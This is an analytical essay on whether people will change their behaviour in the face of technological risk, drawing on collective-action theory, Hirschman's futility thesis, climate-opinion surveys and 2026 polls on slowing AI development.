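# Public opinion and the belief that people will never change their behaviour in response to technological risk

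## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Technological risk is the chance that something people have invented will harm them on a large scale. Nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, laboratory-made viruses and artificial intelligence (AI) all carry this risk. Researchers who study public opinion on these dangers ask how worried people are and which policies they would accept. They also encounter the belief that humanity will not change its behaviour in time, however clear the danger becomes. Surveys find that this belief is widespread, and because it is a claim about the world, evidence can count for or against it.

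In conversation, the claim is that people don't want to change, politicians won't do anything, and it's too late anyway. An Associated Press story about AI, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, reports similar views. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", and expected AI to evolve regardless. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, blamed politicians of both parties for inaction: "You're all just sitting there." Kelly Opp of Albuquerque thought such things progress on their own once they have started, and the speed didn't bother her. These are separate claims, so evidence that Washington was acting could prove Stewart wrong without disproving what Theusch said about himself.

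People also mean different things by the general claim. Some mean that individuals will not change their habits voluntarily. Others mean that institutions (lasting rules or bodies that shape behaviour, such as laws, treaties, regulators and professional norms) will not change in time. Both are forms of the unwillingness belief, the view that people could reduce a danger by changing their behaviour but will not do so. A third group holds the impossibility belief, the view that nothing people do could reduce the danger or that it is already too late.

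If "never" is taken literally, a single counterexample disproves the claim. But most people who say "people will never change" probably mean that too few will change, too slowly. A fair test therefore needs a group of people, a measurable behaviour, and a date by which that behaviour would have to change. Without a date, the evidence can't settle the dispute, because pessimists can dismiss any success as too small and optimists can describe any failure as a delay.

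### Habits and the free rider

The best case for the habits version rests on the collective action problem, a situation in which everyone gains if enough people contribute, but each person is tempted to leave it to others. Someone who benefits without contributing is a free rider. This case does not assume that anyone is stupid, wicked or badly informed.

Suppose that ten households live around a lake and that their waste pollutes it. A filter costs a household $100 a year. Each filter makes the lake cleaner by an amount worth $30 to every household, including the one that paid. If all ten install filters, each gets $300 of cleaner water for $100 and comes out $200 ahead. If nobody does, everyone stays at zero. Here is the position of one household, depending on what the other nine do:

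| Other households with a filter | Net gain if this household installs one | Net gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$70 | $0 |
| 5 | $80 | $150 |
| 9 | $200 | $270 |

In every row the household does $70 better by not installing the filter. More generally, if a contribution costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *n* people, and *k* others contribute, then contributing yields *b*(*k* + 1) − *c* and free riding yields *bk*. The difference is *b* − *c*, however many others contribute. When *b* is smaller than *c* and *nb* is larger than *c*, each person does better by not contributing, but if nobody contributes, everyone is worse off than if they all had. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* makes the same point with farmers and an irrigation system, and calls this a public good game.

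Every household in the example can accept the science of lake pollution completely, which makes the argument a strong objection to the view that more information will fix things. The economist Mancur Olson made the classic version of the argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless the group is quite small or some coercion or special device makes them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

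The habits version would be less plausible if people gave up something of their own for a shared benefit when nobody forced them to and they would gain more by free riding. Experimenters can create this situation with money. In *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, Marwell and Ames (1981) reported eleven closely related experiments with several kinds of participants and concluded that the results cast doubt on a strong version of the free-rider hypothesis. They noted that the hypothesis had been widely accepted mainly because of the theoretical argument and commonplace examples, with little rigorous testing.

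That counts against the claim that nobody will contribute, but much less against the claim that too few will. If four of the ten households install filters, each of the four ends up $20 ahead, but the lake gets only 40% of the possible cleaning and the other six households gain $120 each without contributing. With some dangers, partial effort has no benefit until it passes a threshold, which changes the calculation. Strong evidence against the habits version would have to come from large groups of strangers who make a noticeable sacrifice over years.

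### A law can succeed where persuasion fails

Olson made an exception for groups that use coercion or some special device, but people who quote his argument in support of despair tend to leave this out. If every household without a filter is fined $80, free riding yields $190 and contributing yields $200 when nine neighbours contribute. When no neighbours contribute, free riding yields −$80 and contributing yields −$70. The fine makes installing the filter the better choice in every row of the table, although no household cares more about the lake than it did before.

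Each household compares a world where all ten pay ($200) with a world where none do (zero), so a household that would refuse to act alone still has good reason to vote for a fine that binds everyone, itself included. It can do so without hypocrisy, and "people won't do it voluntarily" therefore doesn't imply "people won't accept a law". An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding similarly argues that the logic of collective action defeats individual restraint on pollution, so societies pass laws that force people to pollute less. This argument is about incentives, and whether a given law works still depends on enforcement.

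A government can also adopt a target without changing how people behave, or people can change first and the law follow. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) criticise what they call individualism, the practice of treating climate change as a matter of private consumption choices. One of their examples is the oil company BP's "Know your carbon footprint" campaign, which invited people to calculate their own emissions and pledge to cut them. They still think individual action can shift norms and build pressure for regulation, which in turn supports changes in individual behaviour.

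So the institutions version needs its own defence, and a good one is that somebody has to impose the fine. Suppose one of the ten households is a tannery, whose filter costs $1,000 and is worth $200 a year to each of the ten. Under a rule that binds them all, the nine ordinary households each gain $370 and the tannery loses $530. The group gains overall, but the tannery has the most at stake and will fight the rule. The nine could cover the tannery's loss for about $59 each, but they would have to organise the payment, which is another collective action problem.

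Between countries the difficulty is worse, because no world government can levy the fine. Each state is in the position of a household and may suspect that its restraint will give an advantage to a rival. Lamb and colleagues quote Josh Manuatu, president of the Australian Young Liberals, who said that if Australia stopped emitting altogether, other countries would increase their emissions. On AI, the Los Angeles Times story reports that President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown because of concern that China would gain. Stewart, the teacher, said she could not understand why a rival's conduct should decide the question. Because a technology can also change in months while a treaty takes years, the forecast that "institutions will not change in time" starts to look realistic.

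Evidence against the institutions version of the claim would be a dated case in which a law, treaty or regulator came into force and changed measured behaviour before the harm was past repair. A pledge should not count. Lamb and colleagues warn that long-term targets without concrete instruments may not lead to action on the ground, and they use the label "all talk, little action" for governments that point to such targets instead of doing more. A defender of the institutions version is entitled to the same standard. A failure supports the claim most strongly when the conditions were favourable, with a cheap remedy, broad public support and few powerful losers.

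### When nothing could help

People who hold the impossibility belief can grant that everyone is willing to change. Their best argument is that the nature of the danger means the change would come too late. Some harms appear long after their causes, so by the time anyone sees the damage, more is already on the way. And once thousands of people know a method, nobody can uninvent it.

Evidence that some action lowered the danger, even slightly, counts against the impossibility belief. One well-documented case is enough to refute the sweeping form ("nothing ever works"). A claim about a particular danger has to be tested with evidence about that danger, because success against one chemical proves little about a virus. People also confuse "too late to prevent all the harm" with "too late to prevent any of it". The first is often true, but it doesn't support the second, and a person who accepts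 only the first still has a reason to act.

Three terms from psychology distinguish these positions. A second-order belief is a belief about what other people think, want or will do. Response efficacy is the belief that an action would reduce the danger. Collective efficacy is the belief that one's group can achieve a goal by acting together. A household on the lake might be sure that filters work (high response efficacy) and that ten households could easily run a scheme together (high collective efficacy), but still expect its neighbours to refuse (a pessimistic second-order belief). That household holds the unwillingness belief. A household that thinks filters are useless holds something close to the impossibility belief, whatever it thinks of its neighbours. Theusch's remark about control doesn't fit either label neatly, because he spoke only of what he could do alone, and someone who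 is powerless alone can still be effective in a group.

A survey question such as "will humanity solve this problem?" mixes all of these. Two people can answer no, one because she thinks the remedy doesn't work and the other because he thinks nobody will pay for it. Learning that their neighbours are willing to pay would change only his mind.

### The futility thesis

Arguments of this kind are much older than AI or climate policy. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that grew into a book, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) examined opposition to three waves of reform: civil rights after the French Revolution, the extension of the vote in the nineteenth century, and the welfare state in the twentieth. He noticed that opponents seldom attacked the reformers' goals directly. They endorsed the goal, sincerely or not, and then argued that the attempt would produce the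 opposite of what reformers wanted (perversity), endanger an earlier achievement (jeopardy), or achieve nothing (futility).

The relevant thesis here is futility, which Hirschman's *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) describes as the argument that attempts at social transformation will fail to "make a dent". On this view, any change is superficial and leaves the deep structure of society as it was. The French journalist Alphonse Karr expressed the idea in the proverb *plus ça change, plus c'est la même chose* (the more things change, the more they stay the same). The Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto developed a scholarly version, arguing that every society, whatever its political arrangements, divides into rulers and ruled, so extending the vote would not change the real distribution of power. In the United States in the 1960s, critics of Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programmes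 charged that the new welfare schemes mainly provided jobs for the people who ran them.

Hirschman's futility thesis only partly matches the unwillingness belief. The critics he described were mostly trying to stop reforms that had been proposed or carried out, whereas a person who says that humanity will never act on a danger is usually predicting that reform won't happen, and may be unhappy about it. Hirschman added in a footnote to the lecture that reactionaries are not the only people who make futility arguments, since groups out of power use them against whoever governs. The two views are most closely linked after a success, when a treaty passes or a regulator starts work and someone who expected nothing can use the futility thesis to call the change cosmetic. Sometimes it is, which is another reason to measure behaviour rather than treat the treaty or regulator as proof of change.

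Hirschman also saw that such predictions can bring about what they predict. A large literature disparaged parliaments and "the masses" from the last third of the nineteenth century onward. He remarked that, to the extent that those writers share the blame for the collapse of democracy in Italy and Germany between the wars, they produced history's most striking self-fulfilling prophecy. He was right to put this conditionally, because the causal claim is hard to prove. But the possibility of such an effect complicates the test. If people fail to act partly because they expect failure, their failure is weaker evidence about what they were capable of.

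### "Change is impossible"

Lamb and colleagues applied this sort of analysis to climate policy, studying how people who accept that climate change is real justify doing little about it. Lamb (2020) wrote for general readers, in *How ‘discourses of delay’ are used to slow climate action*, that such a person may leave the impression that it is "pointless to try". The team first listed arguments from their own knowledge, then refined the list against written testimony to the Massachusetts legislature from 2013 to 2018 and media coverage in Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. They ended with twelve arguments in four groups: shifting responsibility to others, promoting solutions that change little, dwelling on the costs of policy, and surrendering.

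The surrender group consists of "doomism" and "change is impossible". Doomism is the impossibility belief that catastrophe is already unavoidable. "Change is impossible" is the argument that strong climate policy must eventually fail because it would require such deep changes to society, politics or human nature. The team writes that this argument "denies the ability of societies to organize large socio-economic transformations". Despite its name, it is often a more strongly worded unwillingness belief, which holds that a remedy exists but human nature will keep people from accepting it.

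Their main example is a New York Times opinion article. Its author wrote that to stop emitting carbon completely within five or ten years, people would have to reorient almost all economic and social production, which was "scarcely imaginable, much less feasible". That may well be correct, but we can learn very little from it about what is feasible in thirty years. The argument depends on the deadline, so a reader who remembers only the conclusion will believe a much bigger claim than the evidence supports.

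Lamb and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their typology. They did not measure how often people use these arguments, who uses them, or what effect they have. They accept that the arguments often contain partial truths and that people may offer them in good faith, and they decline to attribute motives. I worry more about their criterion than about their list of arguments. An argument counts as delay when, among other things, it implies that taking action is an impossible challenge. If some action really were impossible, pointing this out would be useful.

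Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, added that advocates of climate action also make arguments that delay it, such as insisting on transformational change and ruling out incremental steps.

### Motive and truth

Showing that an argument is convenient for the people who make it does not show that it is false. An oil company gains if the public thinks that nothing can change, and a government that wants to do nothing gains if voters think that other countries will cheat. Manuatu may have disliked climate policy for any number of reasons, but finding out whether other countries would increase their emissions requires evidence about those countries.

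In a hostile review of Albert Hirschman's *A Propensity to Self-Subversion* in the Mises Review (1996), David Gordon quoted Hirschman's concession that finding one of the familiar arguments in use "by no means constitutes in and of itself a refutation". Gordon argued that a critic who doesn't think a proposal's aims are bad can say little against it except that it won't achieve them. He concluded that a scheme that sorts objections into futility, perversity and jeopardy will cover nearly every objection, sound or unsound. He overstates this a little, since a critic can also say that a proposal costs too much, but he is right that classifying an argument does not answer it.

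A speaker's motive matters when people cannot check the facts and have to rely on the speaker's word. A company's statement that a safer process is unworkable then deserves less trust than the same statement from an engineer with nothing to gain. Once there are measurements, the speaker's interests no longer matter. Relying on the measurements also keeps the public from mistaking despair for insight because it is sincere.

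In a later essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman advised reformers to learn the standard objections and take them seriously, because opponents are good at spotting the real dangers in a proposal. He also asked them to give up the mirror image of the futility thesis, the claim that a reform must come because history is on its side. Saying that people always change their behaviour when they need to assumes a fixed law of history, just as saying that they never do.

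## How many people hold the belief

In March 2018, 22% of American adults said that humans could reduce global warming but would not, because people aren't willing to change their behaviour. This was one of the answers offered in the survey, and it closely matches the belief that people will never change. Researchers at Yale University and George Mason University had asked national samples the same question since November 2008, as part of a regular survey of climate opinion.

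Respondents picked the statement closest to their own view from a list of five. The table gives the results of five surveys, in per cent. The columns up to May 2017 come from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2017), and the last column comes from its 2018 report of the same title.

| Statement | Nov 2008 | Jan 2010 | Oct 2015 | May 2017 | Mar 2018 |
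|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans could reduce it, but whether they will do what is needed is unclear | 51 | 45 | 42 | 48 | 49 |
| Humans could reduce it, but "people aren't willing to change their behavior, so we're not going to" | 22 | 17 | 26 | 24 | 22 |
| Humans can't reduce it, even if it is happening | 16 | 15 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| Global warming isn't happening | 5 | 13 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Humans can reduce it and are going to succeed | 6 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

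The share who chose the unwillingness answer changed little in ten years. It was 17% in January 2010 and between 21% and 26% in the other fifteen surveys from November 2008 to May 2017. CleanTechnica's *Latest Poll Shows Americans More Concerned About Climate Change* (2017) reported 25% for October 2017. Most surveys sampled between 1,000 and 1,300 people, and the researchers give a margin of error of about three points, so the drop from 25% to 22% between October 2017 and March 2018 may be due to chance.

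The figure for January 2010 is low partly because more people said that global warming isn't happening. Their share had risen from 5% in November 2008 to 13%, while the share who expected success had risen from 6% to 10%. People who stop believing in a danger also stop predicting that others will fail to deal with it. Among those who didn't deny the problem, the share who gave the unwillingness answer fell only from 23% to 20%.

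The series runs to at least March 2018, but the published reports for April and November 2019 don't include the question. These figures therefore can't show whether people became more or less pessimistic after the pandemic, or after the United States passed a major climate law in 2022.

In the sample, 22% expected failure because people wouldn't change their behaviour, nearly four times the 6% who expected success. That 22% is equivalent to about 55 million of the roughly 250 million adults in the United States in 2018. The most popular answer by far, chosen by about half of the sample, was that the outcome is unclear, so these respondents did not say that people would never change. Another 9% saw no problem to solve. In total, 36% expected failure, and about three in five of them blamed unwillingness to change.

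People can also see others making little effort without concluding that they never will. In May 2017, 48% of respondents said their family and friends made little or no effort to reduce global warming, twice the share who chose the unwillingness answer in the same survey.

### Fewer people think it is too late

The unwillingness belief is more common than the impossibility belief, although the latter is harder to count. In the surveys up to May 2017, between 12% and 20% of people said that humans can't reduce global warming. More people chose unwillingness in each of these surveys, though by only one percentage point in March 2012.

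The 14% of respondents who said in March 2018 that humans can't reduce global warming probably include sceptics as well as people who think that catastrophe is unavoidable. That month, 28% of respondents thought that warming was mostly the result of natural changes in the environment, and people who believe this have no reason to expect much from cutting emissions. The answer also includes the phrase "even if it is happening", so people who doubt that the planet is warming at all can choose it.

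The researchers measure the belief more directly by asking people how strongly they agree or disagree that it is "already too late to do anything about global warming". In *Climate Change in the American Mind*, Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2019) found that 12% agreed in April 2019. Leiserowitz and colleagues found the same share that November, when only 3% agreed strongly. Agreement had been 14% in both November 2013 and December 2018. On this measure, about one American in eight held the impossibility belief about climate change in 2019, a share that had changed little since 2013.

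In November 2013 the researchers asked both questions in one survey, so the answers can be compared at the same point in time. Of the 830 people surveyed, 25% said that humans could reduce global warming but wouldn't because people are unwilling, and 16% said that humans can't reduce it. The researchers report answers to the other question from 726 people, of whom 14% agreed that it was too late and 62% disagreed.

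Agreement that it is "too late" measures only the impossibility belief, so a drop in agreement would not show that fewer people hold the unwillingness belief. Someone who thinks humanity still has a chance but will not take it would also disagree with the statement. Leiserowitz and colleagues describe those who disagree as "more optimistic", which is true only in comparison with those who agree. In the November 2013 survey only 5% expected success, so most of the people who rejected "too late" cannot have been confident that things would turn out well.

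Other questions on the same surveys produced much higher percentages, but they don't measure fatalism. In November 2019, 53% of respondents said they felt very or moderately helpless when they thought about global warming, more than four times the share who thought it was too late. In April 2019, 40% agreed that the actions of a single individual won't make any difference. Someone can believe that and still think that a law, or a few million people acting together, would make a large difference.

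### How the answer options shape the figures

Anyone who chose the unwillingness answer had to accept that humans could reduce global warming, that people aren't willing to change their behaviour, and that humans will therefore fail. Many people might accept the first two without the conclusion. In March 2018, 46% agreed that new technology could solve the problem even if individuals kept living much as they do now. A respondent who believes this, but also that her neighbours will never give up their cars, may still expect success because the cars will be electric. She would not have chosen the unwillingness answer, so 22% may underestimate how many Americans think people won't change their habits.

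People whose real objection was something else may also have chosen the same answer. Doubters who are asked for their reasons cite greed, politics and the difficulty of international cooperation as well as public indifference. None of the five statements mentions governments, companies or other countries. A respondent who expects failure because Congress will block every bill has to choose between "unclear", which is weaker than what he believes, and a statement about people's behaviour, which isn't quite his reason. The question therefore can't separate the habits version of the unwillingness belief (individuals won't change voluntarily) from the institutions version (laws and treaties won't change in time).

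It also doesn't give a date or specify how large a reduction would count as success. One respondent may have had 2030 in mind and another the end of the century, so they could choose different statements even if they expected the same things to happen.

A bigger problem is that the published results have no "don't know" option. The five answers add up to 99% or 100% in each column of the table, so practically everyone appears to have had a view on the future of human behaviour. That is hard to believe, because in the same March 2018 survey, 34% said they had thought about global warming only "a little" before that day, and 16% had not thought about it at all. When the researchers asked whether global warming is happening and allowed people to say they didn't know, 16% did so, and 34% said they didn't know enough to answer when asked what percentage of climate scientists think human-caused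 warming is happening.

Many people without an opinion on the willingness question probably chose "unclear", since it was the closest option to "don't know". If so, the 49% in March 2018 combines people who found the evidence balanced with people who had never considered the matter. But some of those without an opinion may have chosen a gloomier statement because it sounded worldly. Suppose 16% of the sample would have said "don't know" if they could. If they came from all five answers in proportion, the unwillingness figure would fall from 22% to about 18%. If they all came from "unclear", it would stay at 22% and "unclear" would drop to 33%. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody asked the same population the question both with and without a "don't know" option.

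The "too late" question let respondents avoid taking a side. In November 2019, 16% said they didn't know and 5% preferred not to answer. Agreement was 12% among all respondents and about 15% among those who took a side, so the choice of denominator matters less than the question's wording. The April 2019 survey shows how readily people take sides when a question has no neutral option. To the nearest per cent, all respondents either agreed or disagreed that one individual's actions make no difference, whereas 21% took neither side on the "too late" question. The difference in subject could explain some of this contrast, but probably not all of it.

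People's answers also depend on which other statements are available. When the researchers asked directly in March 2018 whether global warming is happening, 14% said no, but only 9% chose "global warming isn't happening" from the five statements about the future. Some of the people who had just said no must have chosen another statement, perhaps "humans can't reduce it, even if it is happening", which is compatible with their view.

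Asking for a probability avoids some of these difficulties but creates others. In May 2017 respondents moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was that global warming would cause human extinction. Only 3% gave no answer, and 39% put the chance at 50% or more. That is surprising if taken literally, because 36% of the same sample expected humanity to fail to reduce warming, a much milder outcome. But 14% put the chance between 50% and 59%, compared with 6% between 40% and 49%. Some people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, so some of the 14% may have meant "don't know".

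Polls often ask how confident people are, and the headline figure then also depends on which answers the writer counts. ABC News/Stanford/Resources for the Future's *Public Backs Action on Global Warming but with Cost Concerns* (2018) reported that two in ten Americans were very confident that efforts to address global warming would reduce it. That figure leaves out people who were only somewhat confident. The question was also about response efficacy (whether the action would work) rather than willingness to act, so the result is not directly comparable with the Yale and George Mason results, though it looks similar. The same poll found that 61% wanted the federal government to do a great deal or a lot about global warming, while 10% thought it was doing that much. These answers don't show whether the people who wanted more action expected the government to take it.

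All of these respondents lived in the United States, which seriously limits what the figures can support. The unwillingness belief is about humanity, but Americans may well have been thinking of other Americans when they considered whether "people" would change. A citizen of a country that has already cut its emissions steeply, or has never emitted much, might answer quite differently. A question on whether other countries will keep their promises would also measure a different kind of doubt, since a person can trust her own government but not foreign ones.

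### No equivalent question about AI

As of October 2026, no published poll about AI appears to offer the answer that humanity could reduce the danger but won't because it is unwilling to change. Any percentage for how many people believe this about AI would therefore be a guess.

The nearest measure is a Fox News poll series on confidence in federal regulation. In 2023, 39% of respondents were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, compared with 36% in 2026. If each poll had about a thousand respondents, that difference would be within sampling error, so it would not be good evidence of a collapse in trust. The remaining 64% in 2026 may include people who didn't know or didn't answer, so they can't all be counted as having no confidence.

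Low confidence in Washington fits several beliefs. One voter may think that politicians won't stand up to the technology companies, which is a form of the unwillingness belief. Another may think that officials would like to regulate AI but don't understand it well enough. A third may think that the technology moves too fast for any law, which comes close to the impossibility belief. Someone who opposes federal regulation on principle might also report no confidence in it. And a voter can distrust the federal government while expecting state laws, courts or foreign regulators to regulate AI. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah teacher who accused both parties of inaction, would plausibly report low confidence too, but her complaint was that politicians could act and hadn't.

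Questions about worry, which pollsters ask far more often, can't substitute for questions about this belief. In US climate surveys, the share of Americans who were very worried about global warming doubled from 11% to 22% between March 2015 and October 2017, according to tables published by Leiserowitz and colleagues. Over the same period, the share who chose the unwillingness answer barely changed, going from 24% to 25%. Support for slowing AI down is no better as a substitute, because people can want a slowdown without expecting one.

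Questions about whether AI development is "inevitable" would be more relevant, but the word has at least two meanings. It can mean that nobody is able to stop AI, or that people are able to stop it but won't. Kelly Opp, the Albuquerque resident who was untroubled by the speed of AI, seemed to mean something like the first. Agreement that AI is inevitable can therefore come from an enthusiast or from someone who expects a disaster. Pollsters could separate the two meanings if they asked the same people both "Can AI be slowed down?" and "Will AI be slowed down?" Someone who answers yes to the first and no to the second may hold the unwillingness belief, or may think that slowing down is a bad idea.

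Adapting the climate question to AI would take more than replacing "global warming" with "the risks of AI". Households burn a good deal of the fuel that warms the planet, so the statement that people aren't willing to change their behaviour has a fairly clear meaning in the climate question. With AI, a small number of companies decide how quickly to build more powerful systems, and governments decide which limits to put on them. A respondent wouldn't know whether "people" meant the companies, the governments or the millions who use chatbots at work. A better statement would specify who has to act, such as "Governments and companies could greatly reduce the risks of AI, but they won't do what is needed in the next ten years." The other options would have to include that they will, that nobody could, that the risks are small to begin with, and "don't know". The last would matter even more than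 it does for climate change, since many people have had only a few years to form an opinion about AI.

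## What the public wants done about AI

In late September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly, according to AP-NORC, the joint polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too fast. Another 27% of adults called the pace "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

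AI was in the headlines that month. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slowdown, and one of the company's researchers had resigned over AI's danger to humanity. A poll by Reuters and Ipsos found that 69% of adults had followed the news about AI companies wanting to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Opinions from such a month might not last, so polls from before and after it are useful too.

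News organisations and universities ran or commissioned most of the main polls of 2026. Politico hired Public First, a London research firm, to survey six countries. The results appeared on the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax (2026), in *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* from Romania's Digi24, and in *Poll* (2026) from The Blaze in the United States. YouGov ran the survey reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Ipsos ran a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in October, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

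The university polls are *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center; *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, from Rutgers; and two from Quinnipiac University, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026). In the table, questions in quotation marks use the polls' wording, and the others are paraphrases.

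| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 Feb–20 Mar | 1,330 US citizens | Has the government done "too little", "about the right amount" or "too much" to regulate AI? | Too little 65, right amount 26, too much 8 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 Mar | 1,397 US adults | Is AI development "moving faster than you expected"? | Faster 51, as expected 38, not as fast 8 |
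| Rutgers | 5 Jul–1 Aug | 5,154 US adults | Strict regulation because of risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | Strict 59, minimal 25 |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 Sept | Over 2,000 in each of six countries | Pause because AI is good enough already, or continue for "significant benefits"? | Pause 45–51, continue 31–40 |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 Sept | 2,051 US adults | Should AI development slow down or stop? Must the US develop AI faster than China? | Slow down, not stop; most say faster than China |
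| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 Sept | 1,277 US adults | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | Good 55, bad 13 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 Sept | US adults | Which of four options is closest to what US AI companies should do? | Slow down 47, stop until safety "can be evaluated" 30 |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 Sept | 2,140 US adults | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | Too fast 64, about right 27, too slow 8 |
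| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 Oct | 2,545 US adults | Is the federal government doing enough to regulate AI? | Not enough about 67, about right 22 |

### From "too fast" to "stop"

People can say that AI is developing too fast without supporting a particular remedy, just as someone can think house prices are rising too fast and still oppose price controls. People who say a slowdown would be good go a little further, but they don't specify who should slow down or by how much. In a pause, companies temporarily stop building more powerful AI. A stop can be permanent or last until companies meet some condition.

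In the American polls from September, 64% said AI is moving too fast, and support fell as the remedy got stronger, from 55% for a slowdown to 48% for a pause and 30% for stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. But part of this pattern comes from the answer options. About 32% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or didn't answer, and 81% of the rest called a slowdown good. In the AP-NORC poll, almost everyone answered, and more than a quarter chose the middle option. Among people who gave an opinion in each poll, a slowdown was more popular than the view that AI is moving too fast.

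Support for a pause varies even more. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of 1,509 American adults were in favour, 16% were against and 17% were unsure. A year later, 48% of Public First's American sample chose a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. Opinion of AI had become more negative in the meantime, so the passage of time probably doesn't explain the lower figure.

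The wording is a better explanation. Verasight told people that some experts had proposed a temporary pause "until stronger regulations are in place", then asked whether they were for or against it. Public First asked respondents to choose between a pause and a rival position that included a benefit. Its pause option also claimed that AI is already good enough, which doesn't suit someone who wants a pause but thinks chatbots still make too many mistakes.

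Some of the highest figures come from organisations with a position on the issue. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The two figures add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of the sample must have supported both, and their answers don't show which policy they preferred.

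In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The proposal would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would also ban "superintelligent" AI. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of respondents agreed with it. Respondents gave a single answer about both measures, so the poll doesn't show how many would support only one of them.

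Support for stopping AI also depends on which other options a poll offers. Quinnipiac's option of stopping until safety can be evaluated is close to what Verasight called a pause, but it got less than half as much support. Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, which 47% chose. Together, 77% of that sample wanted companies to slow down or stop, but most of them chose slowing down, so a campaigner who quotes the 77% as support for a halt overstates that support. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

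### Slower, but ahead of China

CBS News found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development, and that most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. It asked about these separately, so respondents didn't have to choose between them. Some must have held both views, because two majorities in the same sample always overlap. If 60% wanted a slowdown and 70% wanted to stay ahead of China (invented figures), at least 30% must have wanted both.

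Those people need not be contradicting themselves. The United States could slow down and stay ahead if its lead were long enough, or if China slowed down too. Slowing down together would take some kind of agreement, and American voters are divided about working with other countries. In a May 2026 poll conducted jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, Fox News (2026) found that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone.

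When pollsters ask Americans to choose between developing AI carefully and staying ahead of other countries, large majorities choose caution. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In a Fox News survey of registered voters, eight in ten preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of "countries like China" (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

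The split was almost the same when a poll question didn't mention a rival. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% wanted rapid advances, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Mentioning China therefore seems to matter less than whether respondents have to give something up to stay ahead. The comparison is rough because the polls had different samples and dates. A pollster could test the effect properly by mentioning China to a random half of one sample.

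These questions also make caution an easy choice, since few people would say they want AI developed irresponsibly. AP-NORC avoided this problem by asking about each priority separately. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. This is compatible with the CBS result, because someone can agree that the United States should be faster than China and still consider competing with China only somewhat important.

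In Public First's six-country poll, majorities in several countries thought it acceptable for their own country to trail others in AI if that meant a safer and more responsible approach, according to Digi24. Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 were less willing to fall behind. Irtafax reported that nearly half of them thought the United States should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks. On the question about a pause, 44% of them favoured pausing and 40% favoured continuing.

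All six countries are in North America and western Europe, so the figures can't show whether people in China, India or Japan want a pause. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, including some in the Asia-Pacific region, but deals with awareness, concern and trust. More people were concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and more trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate it than trusted the United States or China. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, a commentary on a nine-country survey, describes a demand for "rules, not bans" in Europe. CBS News found roughly the same in the United States.

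### Who should manage it

Americans agree that AI should have rules, but they disagree about who should write them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 97% said AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. The US government was chosen as the rule-maker by 54%, and 53% chose companies working together on a shared set of rules, so some must have chosen both. Only 16% would let each company make its own. There was more agreement on testing, with 72% wanting independent experts to test AI systems before release.

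CBS News also found that people wanted companies and government to share responsibility, and few wanted to leave it to companies alone. More people wanted government to restrict AI than to promote it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% trusted them a lot.

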